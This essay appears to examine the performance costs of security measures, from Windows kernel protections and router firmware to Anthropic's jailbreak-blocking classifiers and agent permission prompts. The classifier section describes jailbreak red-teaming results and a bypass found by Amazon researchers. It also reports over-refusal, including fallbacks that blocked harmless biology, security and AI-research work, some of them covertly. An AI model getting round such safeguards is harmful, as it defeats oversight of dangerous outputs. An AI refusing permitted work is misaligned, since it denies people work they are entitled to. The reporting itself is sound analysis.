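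Microsoft has less control than either company. It can't design a processor around a Windows feature, and its kernel has to run drivers from many hardware makers.

The memory integrity feature in Windows protects the kernel from code that an attacker has added. Windows uses the processor's support for virtual machines to run a small, separate environment that even the main kernel can't alter. This environment checks that all code has a valid signature before it can run in the kernel. It also applies the rule behind non-executable memory to the kernel, so an attacker who has taken over a driver can't simply write new instructions into kernel memory and run them.

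The extra checks take time, and the slowdown depends on the processor and the program. Newer chips have a feature that speeds up the checks, while older ones do the same job with slower software. Windows may also block an old driver that breaks the rules, and the device it controls then stops working.

Microsoft turned memory integrity on by default on many new Windows 11 PCs but let users turn it off. In 2022 it published instructions for gamers, in which it acknowledged that the feature could reduce performance on some machines. Gamers could turn it off while playing and back on afterwards, but Microsoft warned that the PC might be vulnerable while it was off.

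Companies rarely explain how to disable their own protections, but Microsoft's advice makes sense for a product it only partly controls. Gamers choose hardware by comparing frame rates and are likely to notice a slowdown that an office worker wouldn't. If the feature had been compulsory, their complaints might have led Microsoft to stop enabling it by default for everyone. The risk is that gamers who turn the protection off will forget to turn it back on, just as the organisation using Hewlett-Packard's stack protection forgot to switch from warnings to blocking.

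Google made exceptions to its bounds checks too, but its engineers knew which code they were exempting and could review each exception. Microsoft can't examine every game on every PC, so it lets users decide whether to turn off memory integrity, and turning it off removes that protection from the whole kernel.

### Have AI-found flaws changed what companies will pay?

In 2026 AI systems caused a surge in newly discovered software flaws. There is a good argument that this should make mitigations more valuable, because they can protect against unpatched flaws. A patch removes only one flaw, and only after someone has written it and users have installed it.

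Rebert and Kern's 2024 Google report, *Secure by Design*, described the underlying problem before the surge. The automated tool syzkaller had found more than 5,000 bugs in the Linux kernel. Hundreds were unfixed at any time, and the backlog had been growing since 2017. If people were already finding bugs faster than they could fix them, AI could make the gap much wider.

The documented decisions don't yet show companies acting on this argument. Apple's attack team started work on Memory Integrity Enforcement in 2020, Google made bounds checks a default in 2024, and Google announced Advanced Protection in 2025, all before the surge. During the surge, Google launched the Pixel 11 without usable tagging. Google's reversal in December would fit the argument, but Keverenge doesn't connect it to AI-found flaws, and Google didn't change the default for ordinary users.

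It may be too early to tell. Apple took about five years to get from a specification to a phone, so a chipmaker that changed its plans in 2026 would have little to show yet. Companies could also respond by spending more on patching or by rewriting old code in safer languages, without changing their mitigations. Software defaults can change much faster than hardware. Google could turn on tagging for every Pixel that supports it with an ordinary update, but it had not done so as of early December 2026.

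## Routers and other embedded devices, and what speed is worth to users

Home routers usually run Linux. The GCC compiler has been able to add stack canaries since 2005, but most router makers still weren't using them in 2022.

Routers, security cameras and network storage boxes are embedded devices, computers built into a product for a particular job. The manufacturer supplies their software, called firmware, as one package. The owner can install updates but has no practical way to add a mitigation that the manufacturer left out.

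### What three million files contained

Earlier researchers had often blamed missing mitigations on hardware that couldn't support them. Yu, Del Nin and colleagues (2022), in *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, checked whether manufacturers used mitigations when the hardware could support them. They chose devices that run Linux, which tend to have more capable processors, and mitigations that standard tools had offered for more than three years.

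The researchers downloaded 18,020 firmware packages from 38 vendors and managed to unpack 10,685 of them, which contained about 3 million programs and libraries. A program with canaries calls a particular function when it finds that a canary has changed, so they searched each file for that function's name. If a file's function names had been removed, they searched for the error message that the function prints and checked that other code called the function. They ran the same tests on 34,000 files from Debian for comparison.

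Two of the five mitigations they looked for are new here. Read-only relocation (RELRO) stops an attacker from changing a program's table of library addresses, and Fortify Source replaces some of C's unchecked copying functions with versions that check the length. The last column gives the slowdown that each mitigation added on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, when Yu and colleagues turned them on one after another:

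| Mitigation | All embedded files | Average vendor | Debian | Added slowdown (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable stack | 76.2% | 41.5% | 99.7% | 0 |
| Stack canaries | 29.7% | 10.7% | 85.3% | 6.6 |
| Position-independent code | 11.6% | 16.5% | 94.0% | 1.85 |
| RELRO | 18.3% | 5.2% | 98.1% | 2.25 |
| Fortify Source | 22.5% | 3.5% | 55.6% | 0.2 |

Synology and QNAP, which make network storage, supplied more than half of the files and used canaries fairly often. Without those two companies, the rate of canary use falls from an already low 29.7% to 3.28%.

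AVM, a German router maker, had canaries in 81.5% of its files, while eleven other vendors had none that the tests could detect. Weidenbach and vom Dorp had already judged that AVM did better than the other vendors in most respects in their *Home Router Security Report 2020*, which covered 127 routers from seven vendors. Schneier quotes their judgment in *Router Security*.

Protection showed little sign of improving over time. Yu and colleagues followed about 280,000 files through successive versions of the same firmware. Vendors added canaries to 438 of the files and removed them from 284. Devices exposed to the internet were no better protected than less connected ones such as radio players.

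### Overhead doesn't fit the pattern

Together, these five mitigations slowed the Raspberry Pi by 10.9% on a set of calculation-heavy tests and made program files 17.3% larger. The slowdown is slightly above the 10% ceiling that Szekeres and colleagues proposed, and canaries alone had more overhead than their survey reported. A router spends much of its time waiting for data, so the slowdown in use is probably smaller. The larger files could matter on a device with very little storage.

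But vendors did not favour the mitigations with the least overhead, as we would expect if overhead were the main reason. Fortify Source added only 0.2 points and no file size, yet it had the lowest average rate of use across vendors. About 22% of the files used a small C library that doesn't support it, and leaving those out raises its overall rate from 22.5% to 36.5%. A non-executable stack added no overhead and was still missing from about a quarter of the programs. AVM, which also sold routers, put canaries in most of its files even though they had the highest overhead of the five mitigations.

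Yu and colleagues thought overhead might have deterred some vendors, but chose not to ask them for ethical reasons. Their evidence for other causes comes from the firmware.

### Old tools and borrowed parts

Many vendors build their firmware with an automated tool such as Buildroot, which assembles a complete Linux system. Buildroot didn't fully support canaries until 2013, eight years after GCC did. Vendors used versions of Buildroot that were five years old on average, so a typical vendor couldn't have got canaries this way until about 2018. Most of the 690 packages that Yu and colleagues could trace to Buildroot were built with versions released in 2012 or earlier.

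The Linux kernels were just as old, released an average of 65 months before the vendor's build. Only 159 of 2,831 kernels had canaries. Vendors may have had a sensible reason to use old kernels, since one that already works is less likely to break the product than a new one.

Vendors also reuse compiled files. On average, the same file appeared in 11 firmware packages, and more than 11,000 files appeared in the products of several vendors. A company that receives a compiled file without its source code can't rebuild it with canaries. In 369 devices, Yu and colleagues found 1,360 files affected by a known memory flaw. These files came from a software kit by the chip maker Realtek, and only 3.5% of them had canaries.

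Vom Dorp and Helmke (2022), in *Home Router Security Report 2022*, examined 122 home routers from seven unnamed vendors and gave the vendors a chance to respond. They found mitigations about as common as in 2020, and only one vendor had canaries in more than 5% of its programs. Another vendor told them that the chip makers' software kits determined which kernel it could use. Vom Dorp and Helmke answered that this only moved the problem from the router makers to their suppliers.

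A third vendor defended its use of MIPS processors, which are common in routers but often can't enforce non-executable memory. It said it also had to consider connections, speed, power use and which chips it could buy during a shortage, and that no suitable MIPS router chip had the feature. The MIPS specification had included it since 2015. The vendor's reasons may well explain the missing non-executable memory, but they don't explain the missing canaries, which don't need a special processor.

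Yu and colleagues describe another obstacle on MIPS, where Linux used to need an executable stack because it put small pieces of code there to imitate certain arithmetic instructions. A kernel patch removed this need in 2016. Across all the firmware, the share of programs with a non-executable stack rose from almost zero before 2010 to nearly 100% in the newest releases, probably because vendors were moving to newer kernels. The use of canaries did not rise as steadily. Vendors seem to have adopted the protection that came with an ordinary upgrade and neglected those they had to enable themselves.

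A newer but much smaller study, Forescout's *Rough Around the Edges*, provides similar evidence. It examined the latest firmware available in January 2024 for five cellular routers, a type that connects places such as electrical substations to the internet. On average, 31% of the files had canaries. MDEX and Unitronics base their firmware on an operating system from Teltonika, another of the vendors. Teltonika's own, more recent version had canaries in most of its programs, but theirs didn't. Forescout suggests that Teltonika's changes hadn't yet reached them.

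Canaries are even rarer on microcontrollers, the small chips in simple devices, where earlier researchers found them in fewer than 0.2% of firmware samples. Some developers don't know that the protection is available. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025) reports interviews with entrants in a competition to build secure microcontroller systems. Some knew what canaries were but thought they would have to write the instructions by hand, and one wrongly believed that embedded systems usually didn't offer them. If people who enter a security contest don't know that a compiler can add canaries, other developers may not either.

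### Why the market doesn't correct it

Replacing old tools takes work, but vendors could pay for it. *The Economics of Hardware Security* (Hastings, 2023), a doctoral thesis proposal at Columbia University, uses several ideas from economics to explain why technology companies often don't spend money on security.

One problem is moral hazard, where someone can be careless because other people bear the consequences. A router maker that skips a mitigation saves its engineers' time, but the router's owner is the one who gets hacked. Criminals have also combined large numbers of hacked devices into networks that attack other people's systems, in which case the owner may suffer little and never notice.

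When buyers can't tell which companies are careless, they can't punish them, and the result is what economists call a market for lemons. Suppose buyers would pay $60 for an ordinary router and $80 for one they knew to be well protected, which costs $72 to make. If half the routers on sale are protected but buyers can't tell which, they will pay about $70 for any of them. The maker of the protected router loses $2 on each sale and stops making it. Only ordinary routers are left, although buyers would have paid enough to cover the $72 if they could have identified the protected one.

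Hastings argues that visible speed makes this worse. Suppose two laptop makers could each add a defence that slows their machines by 10%. If only one adds it, that company loses customers, because reviewers' speed tests reveal the slowdown but not the protection. So each does better by leaving the defence out, whatever the other does. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties acting in their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. It is a dilemma only if the companies would benefit from both having the defence, for example through fewer embarrassing attacks. If moral hazard is strong enough, they may be content with neither having it.

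Chip makers seem to have been in roughly this position. *Beyond Spectre* (2019), the National Academies' summary of a workshop, records the view that one reason they concentrated on speed was that they could measure it, unlike security. The dilemma explains less about routers, because few people would notice a router becoming a few percent slower. Moral hazard and buyers' ignorance probably matter more there.

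Chip makers, operating-system developers and compiler developers can all do something about memory errors, so each can also leave the problem to the others. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2020) argued that hardware stays insecure because everyone tries to avoid paying for security. The router vendor that pointed to its chip maker's software kit fits this description.

### Paying people to use a slower computer

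The laptop makers' dilemma depends on customers caring a lot about speed. Hastings, Chilton and Sethumadhavan (2023) tried to measure how much they care in *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* They recruited adults working in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay, and had them install a program that could slow their Windows computer's processor. On two test machines, benchmark scores fell almost in proportion to processor speed.

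In one experiment, people received a single offer of between $0 and $10 a day to use their main computer with its processor slowed by 10%, 20% or 30%. After each 24 hours, those who accepted could stop or continue for another day at the same payment, for up to 7 days, or 14 for the largest slowdown. The researchers checked the processor's speed for signs of cheating, and counted people as accepting only if they lasted the full period. They then estimated the price at which a person became more likely than not to accept.

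In a separate experiment on permanent slowdowns, people did three nearly identical sets of computer chores, such as finding a picture online and putting it in a Word document. The program secretly slowed the computer during the second or third set. It then told them about the slowdown and asked a series of hypothetical yes-or-no questions to find the lowest one-off payment for which they would accept it forever.

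Finally, 306 people answered both kinds of question in an online survey, without any slowdown or real offer.

| Slowdown | Real offer, per day (95% interval) | Survey, per day (95% interval) | One-off, after the chores | Survey, one-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.27 ($1.54–3.02), 26 people | $11.15 ($7.66–15.38) | $381, 21 people | $499 |
| 20% | $4.07 ($3.39–4.74), 29 people | $22.85 ($14.69–41.40) | $457, 24 people | $1,214 |
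| 30% | $4.44 ($3.40–5.50), 30 people | $24.92 ($17.31–39.70) | $853, 22 people | $3,723 |

(The paper's introduction gives $823 instead of $853.)

Survey respondents asked for about five times as much per day as people given real offers. Hastings and colleagues think people learned from trying a slower computer that it wasn't so bad, and point out that all but one of those who took the first day's money carried on to the end. They conclude that resistance to slowdowns is more psychological than practical and may be needlessly holding back security.

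The second half of that explanation is plausible, but experience can't account for most of the gap in daily prices. People in the daily experiment had to accept or refuse the first offer before their computer slowed down, so at that point they had no more experience than the people in the survey. The gap probably comes from the real money, the kind of person who took part, or the range of prices. Offers went up to $20 in the survey but only $10 in the experiment, and the survey's figures for 20% and 30% are extrapolations beyond $20. Experience is a better explanation for the one-off payments, where people had tried the slowdown before naming a price.

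The volunteers may also have tolerated slowdowns more readily than the average laptop buyer would, perhaps because they cared less about their computers or needed the money more. They had to let strangers' software control their computers, and Hastings says that many people refused. The groups, each with fewer than 31 people, were large enough to show that a 10% slowdown bothered the volunteers less than a 20% one, but too small to show a difference between 20% and 30%. The study also didn't test slowdowns below 10%, the range where nearly all successful mitigations fall.

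Even at the low price of $2.27 a day, a 10% slowdown costs a user about $830 a year. Hastings and colleagues calculate that if a security flaw costs users $1,000 a year on average, a fix with 10% overhead would be worth having but one with 30% overhead wouldn't. Few single mitigations can be worth $830 a year to an ordinary user. But people would accept a permanent 10% slowdown for $381, which is less than six months of the daily payments. The researchers suggest that people reason differently about small regular sums and long-term losses. I think it is safest to treat these figures as evidence that surveys exaggerate people's dislike of slowdowns, not as a price for any particular mitigation.

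### What a delay cost Google

A company that runs a service can lose money from delays too small for most users to complain about. *Speed Matters* (Brutlag, 2009) describes experiments in which Google delayed some people's search results by 100 to 400 milliseconds. Over four to six weeks, those people did 0.2% to 0.6% fewer searches.

Google users given a 400-millisecond delay did 0.44% fewer searches in the first three weeks and 0.76% fewer in the next three, so they weren't getting used to it. After Google removed the delay, they still did 0.21% fewer searches over the following five weeks. Brutlag advised website designers to think twice about any feature that slows a site if its benefit is unproven.

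Unlike the volunteers with slower laptops, who had agreed to a deal and stuck to it, Google's users hadn't agreed to anything and could search less. For a company of Google's size, even a half-percent drop in searches matters. Mitigations with very low overhead could still be acceptable. On a page that takes half a second to arrive, the 0.30% overhead of Google's later bounds checks would add about 1.5 milliseconds, far less than the shortest delay in the experiments.

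### FairShare: a required budget for security

If companies avoid security because their rivals would gain an advantage, a regulator could make all of them give up the same amount of speed. Hastings, Piersma and Sethumadhavan (2022), in *COMMAND*, proposed a rule of this kind, and Hastings later developed it into a scheme called FairShare. It has four steps:

1. A regulator requires products in a certain sector, such as healthcare, to devote a minimum percentage of their resources to security. This covers both development spending and the finished device's processor time or energy.
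2. Each vendor chooses its own defences and publishes how it uses the budget.
3. The device estimates how much processor time its defences are using and keeps a log that the owner can check.
4. The regulator tests products, fines vendors that fall short, and might offer owners tax credits for sending in their logs.

To show that a device could do the third step, Hastings trained a small neural network to estimate overhead from the processor's built-in activity counters. It gave accurate estimates for the two defences tested.

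The main objection to FairShare is that it measures spending instead of protection, so a vendor could meet the requirement with slow, useless defences. Hastings replies that vendors would have to spend the budget anyway, so they would compete to get the most out of it and advertise the results. But that requires someone to tell good defences from bad ones. Hastings concedes that buyers can't and hopes expert reviewers will do it for them.

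A fixed percentage also reduces the reward for making defences efficient. Apple worked for years to make memory tagging fast, but under FairShare it would have to use the processor time it saved on other defences. That could improve security while there are useful defences left to add, but after that it would waste processor time.

The size of the budget is also doubtful. Hastings simulated a game between attackers and defenders and found that defenders usually lost least when they devoted 20–40% of their resources to security. But that budget was a share of the defenders' wealth, and the simulation doesn't show that a laptop should devote the same share of its processor time. Even 20% is twice the overhead that software makers have generally tolerated. Hastings also acknowledges that an isolated computing cluster and a router on the public internet may need different percentages, and that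 small companies could struggle to comply.

For routers, a regulator could require canaries and the other standard mitigations by name. Hastings and colleagues object that such checklists adapt slowly to new threats, but that matters less when the missing protections are about twenty years old. Enforcement would still be a problem. According to *Virtual Reality, Real Problems* (2025), a study of headset firmware, Android's compatibility rules call for five mitigations to be always on, including control-flow integrity. Yet even on Google's own phones, most C and C++ files lacked control-flow integrity in 2022.

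## Classifiers that block dangerous requests to AI models

In January 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a safeguard that added about 24% to the computing power needed to answer requests. Very few exploit mitigations with that much overhead have become defaults. A year later Anthropic's researchers had a version that added about 1%. But the safeguard also blocks some harmless requests, and Anthropic chose to block many more of them when it released a much more capable model in June 2026.

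### How the classifiers work

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads the conversation and can stop it. The main model still has its dangerous knowledge, just as a program with a stack canary still has its bug.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system with two classifiers, both of them language models that Anthropic had retrained for the job:

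1. The input classifier reads the user's request. It blocks requests that look dangerous, or that try to arrange for an answer in code.
2. The main model starts to answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful.
3. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

The "constitution" is a written list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, it prohibits help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. Another AI model uses the list to write thousands of example conversations, including translated and disguised ones, and the classifiers learn from these. To cover a new subject, the developer rewrites the list and retrains the classifiers.

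The classifiers use computing power and can delay answers. Checking a finished answer before showing it would make the user wait, so the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. This means the user may already have read something harmful when the classifier stops the answer. Sharma and colleagues found that this happened in 1.17% of attacks in one test.

The third cost is false refusals. Lowering the classifier's threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so the developer has to decide how many false refusals to accept.

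### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten of its questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, so the company couldn't have sold it.

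An improved version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless subjects and new thresholds, and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused 19 more, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

The 23.7% overhead is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices, not a measurement. The average request in the sample was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. The classifiers process nearly everything the main model reads, so the overhead depends mostly on how much they cost per token compared with the main model. The same classifiers would add a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model.

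Together, these results are less conclusive than they look separately, because people spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused 44% of traffic, while the version with few refusals faced only automated attacks. Anthropic later held a public challenge with another version. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. The classifiers made complete jailbreaks rare and slow to develop, but not impossible.

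### Checking cheaply first

The original output classifier read the answer without the request, so an answer in disguised language could look harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This worked better, but it increased the compute the safeguard needed by 50%.

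They reduced the cost by checking in two stages. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to an expensive one, which makes the decision. If the cheap check costs *a* per exchange, the expensive check costs *b*, and a fraction *f* of exchanges goes to the second stage, the average cost is

C = a + f × b.

In the first staged version, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If running the second-stage classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the staged version takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half as much. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, so sending fewer exchanges to the second stage would save little. Saving more required a first-stage classifier that used less compute.

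Cunningham and colleagues did this with a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers, which it normally discards. A probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. With a probe, *a* is almost zero. For one open model, the researchers calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

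In the final version, the probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. If the previous generation's compute use is set at 100, running the separate classifier on all traffic would use about 50. The formula gives 0.055 × 50 = 2.75, fairly close to the reported 3.5. If the previous generation added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one adds 3.5% as much, or 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, one of its larger models.

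| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Staging also lets the first-stage probe flag too many exchanges without annoying users. Of every 2,000 exchanges, the probe sends about 110 to the second stage, and the system refuses one.

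The like-for-like drop in refusals is about a third, from 0.073% for the previous generation in the table to 0.05%. Anthropic describes the drop as 87% because it starts from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The final version also refused slightly more than the two before it. These figures include correct refusals, so the rate of false refusals was lower.

The evidence that the final version stops more attacks than the exchange classifier is weak. At the exchange classifier's rate, testers would have found about two serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. They found one, a difference that could easily be chance. The roughly 40-fold drop in compute is far too large to be chance.

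Part of the saving came from newer models and better engineering, which had already cut the compute used by the more demanding classifier by two-thirds before staging was added. As with bounds checks at Google, the overhead of the first working version was a poor guide to the overhead after a year of work by people who wanted to use the safeguard.

### What ran in production

Anthropic first used the classifiers in a product in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company hadn't determined whether Opus 4 was that capable, but couldn't rule it out. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons.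 Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, didn't get the new protections.

The version with 24% overhead seems never to have run in an ordinary product. Cunningham and colleagues write that its overhead and refusals limited its "deployment viability". According to the safeguards report, the production classifiers were smaller than those in the public challenge and had a lower target for false refusals. Anthropic therefore accepted some overhead before the 1% version existed, but described it only as "moderate".

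The 0.05% figure comes from a one-month "shadow deployment" on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, the new system runs alongside the product and engineers record what it would have blocked.

In 2022, Jan Leike forecast that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He later moved to Anthropic and co-wrote both papers. Anthropic's decisions fit his forecast but don't confirm it, because the 24% version also refused many more requests.

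### Accepting more refusals to release sooner

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. In the system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved organisations.

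When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. A fallback is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, though it may be a worse one. It is also milder than a false alarm from most exploit mitigations, which stops a healthy program.

Fallbacks were common. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Users were probably running into the classifiers far more often than in the earlier test, where 0.05% of exchanges were refused, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests.

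Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Training a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, Anthropic accepted a performance tax to avoid a time-to-deployment tax, and most of the performance tax fell on people who ask about biology.

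Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its cybersecurity classifiers have a "safety margin", which means they intentionally block many requests that are probably harmless so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. In the month before the launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams, so the safeguards required more staff time as well as computing.

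Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models because Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic apparently had to accept the extra false refusals to get the model back on sale, even though blocking this technique prevented little that attackers couldn't do elsewhere.

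Anthropic then narrowed the blocks. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and school questions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards than with Fable 5. Some of that reduction came from a change in policy rather than better accuracy. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, the new model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the safeguards had previously restricted.

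### Who pays

Anthropic pays for the computing that the classifiers use, at least at first, and could pass the cost on through its prices. The refusals affect a small group of users, so a system with a low average refusal rate can still be nearly unusable for some people. Suppose a system refuses 0.05% of all requests, biology makes up 1% of requests, and all the refused requests are about biology. The system would then refuse 5% of biology requests, a hundred times the average rate.

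Something similar happened with Fable 5. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to its less capable Opus models. The blocked subjects included virology, toxicology and drug design, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

Security professionals have a similar problem. Anthropic lists penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems, among the things Fable 5's classifiers block. It acknowledges that this is part of security professionals' daily work, and says it differs from a crime in who does it and with whose permission. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't reliably tell who the user is or whether they have permission.

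Users may also have to pay for blocked requests, even harmless ones. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the company charges for biology requests even if it blocks them before the model has written anything. The fallback answer costs extra, although Anthropic credits part of the cost of switching. It charges this way to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and says that false refusals are rarer in biology than in most other categories.

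The same classifiers check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that the user didn't write can also trigger a fallback.

Some false refusals were hard to explain. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. Famulare wrote that the model fell back at the start of nearly every session, including one where the only input was "hello!".

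*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testing organisations said they couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because a weaker model answered some of the questions as a fallback. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

Anthropic's results for the next version allow a rough estimate of the lost ability. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards probably account for most of that five-point gap. A customer comparing published scores would see the lower number but not the attacks the safeguards prevent. Hastings described the same problem for laptop makers.

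The angriest reaction concerned a safeguard that users couldn't see. Anthropic had announced in the system card that it would secretly make Fable 5 less helpful with a narrow set of requests about developing advanced AI models. After AI researchers complained, including safety experts who usually agree with the company, it made the blocks visible. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that false refusals might increase while the company refined the new classifiers. As with STIBP in Linux, people objected to a loss of performance that nobody had told them about.

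It is also debatable whether these blocks are a safety cost. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to want others building advanced models with Fable, but that those reasons may be more about competition than safety.

### Exemptions for vetted users

Anthropic has offered exemptions since the first deployment. In 2025 it checked by hand whether an organisation was legitimate, had followed Anthropic's usage rules and had adequate security. Approved organisations could use the model without some of the blocks, while Anthropic continued to monitor them.

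By the time of Fable 5.1, there were two formal programmes. The Cyber Verification Program gave security professionals access to some Opus and Sonnet models with lighter safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, offered Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, but had enrolled only its first participants. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

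In principle, exemptions solve the problem that a classifier can't identify who is asking, but they shift the burden from refusals to vetting. A large drug company can fill in forms and pass a security review more easily than a student or a small laboratory can, and researchers outside the US had to wait regardless. Google's programmers could exempt code from bounds checks after a colleague had reviewed it, but Anthropic has to review people, and thousands of them may have a good reason to ask.

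Each exemption also gives attackers a way around the safeguard. Anthropic's 2025 report discusses attackers who might exploit a trusted user's access, and says the company pays outside firms to watch for leaked login keys, especially from exempt organisations.

### Developers without such a layer

In early 2025, most developers relied on training alone to block dangerous requests. In Anthropic's automated test, 86% of attacks succeeded against a model protected only by training, although the testers had chosen attacks that were likely to work. According to the safeguards report, separate classifiers were not yet the standard approach in May 2025.

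OpenAI has since used a similar design. Cunningham and colleagues describe its system as a fast check for whether a conversation is about biology, followed by a check that uses more computing power if it is. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for an attempted attack. A subject filter is simpler to build, but it sends all biology conversations, including students' homework questions, to the second stage. This uses more computing power but doesn't cause more refusals, as long as the second stage is accurate.

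A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't require anyone to use a classifier. It can publish one alongside the model, but using it is opt-in, so people who want to make dangerous requests can run the model without it.

That limits what any one company's classifiers can achieve. The argument for keeping them is strongest where the guarded model can do something that others can't, and it weakens as less guarded models catch up. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in June. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity takes this into account by giving the lowest rating to a jailbreak that reveals nothing beyond what existing tools can do, however well it works.

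Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and wants governments to turn shared rules into regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models. A company that already blocks more requests than its rivals has a commercial reason to want this as well as a safety one, because equal rules would remove some of the disadvantage of refusing requests that a competitor answers. But a biologist with a harmless question would then have fewer models to turn to.

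## Permission prompts and sandboxes for AI agents

Fable 5's classifiers stop the model from answering certain requests. An AI agent also runs commands, edits files and sends messages, so a harmless request can end with a deleted database. The simplest safeguard is to make the agent ask its user before it acts. Microsoft tried this with ordinary programs in Windows Vista and published figures on how people responded.

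### User Account Control

Three quarters of Windows machines had a single account with administrator rights, which let its owner change anything on the computer. Any program the owner ran could do the same, and many programs had come to rely on those rights even though their tasks didn't need them.

Vista's User Account Control (UAC) gave programs ordinary rights even when an administrator ran them. If a program wanted to change the system, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to approve. Other programs couldn't reach the dimmed screen, so a virus couldn't click the approval button.

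People complained a lot about Windows Vista's permission prompts. In *User Account Control* (2008), Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, reported that one user objected to confirming "what I just told the computer to do". In Vista's first months, half of all sessions included at least one prompt. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of the prompts, and 91% after Vista's first major update. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt.

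Microsoft made User Account Control (UAC) annoying partly on purpose. David Cross, who had worked on UAC, told a security conference that "the reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users", according to CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008). He said Microsoft also wanted software makers to stop writing programs that required administrator rights.

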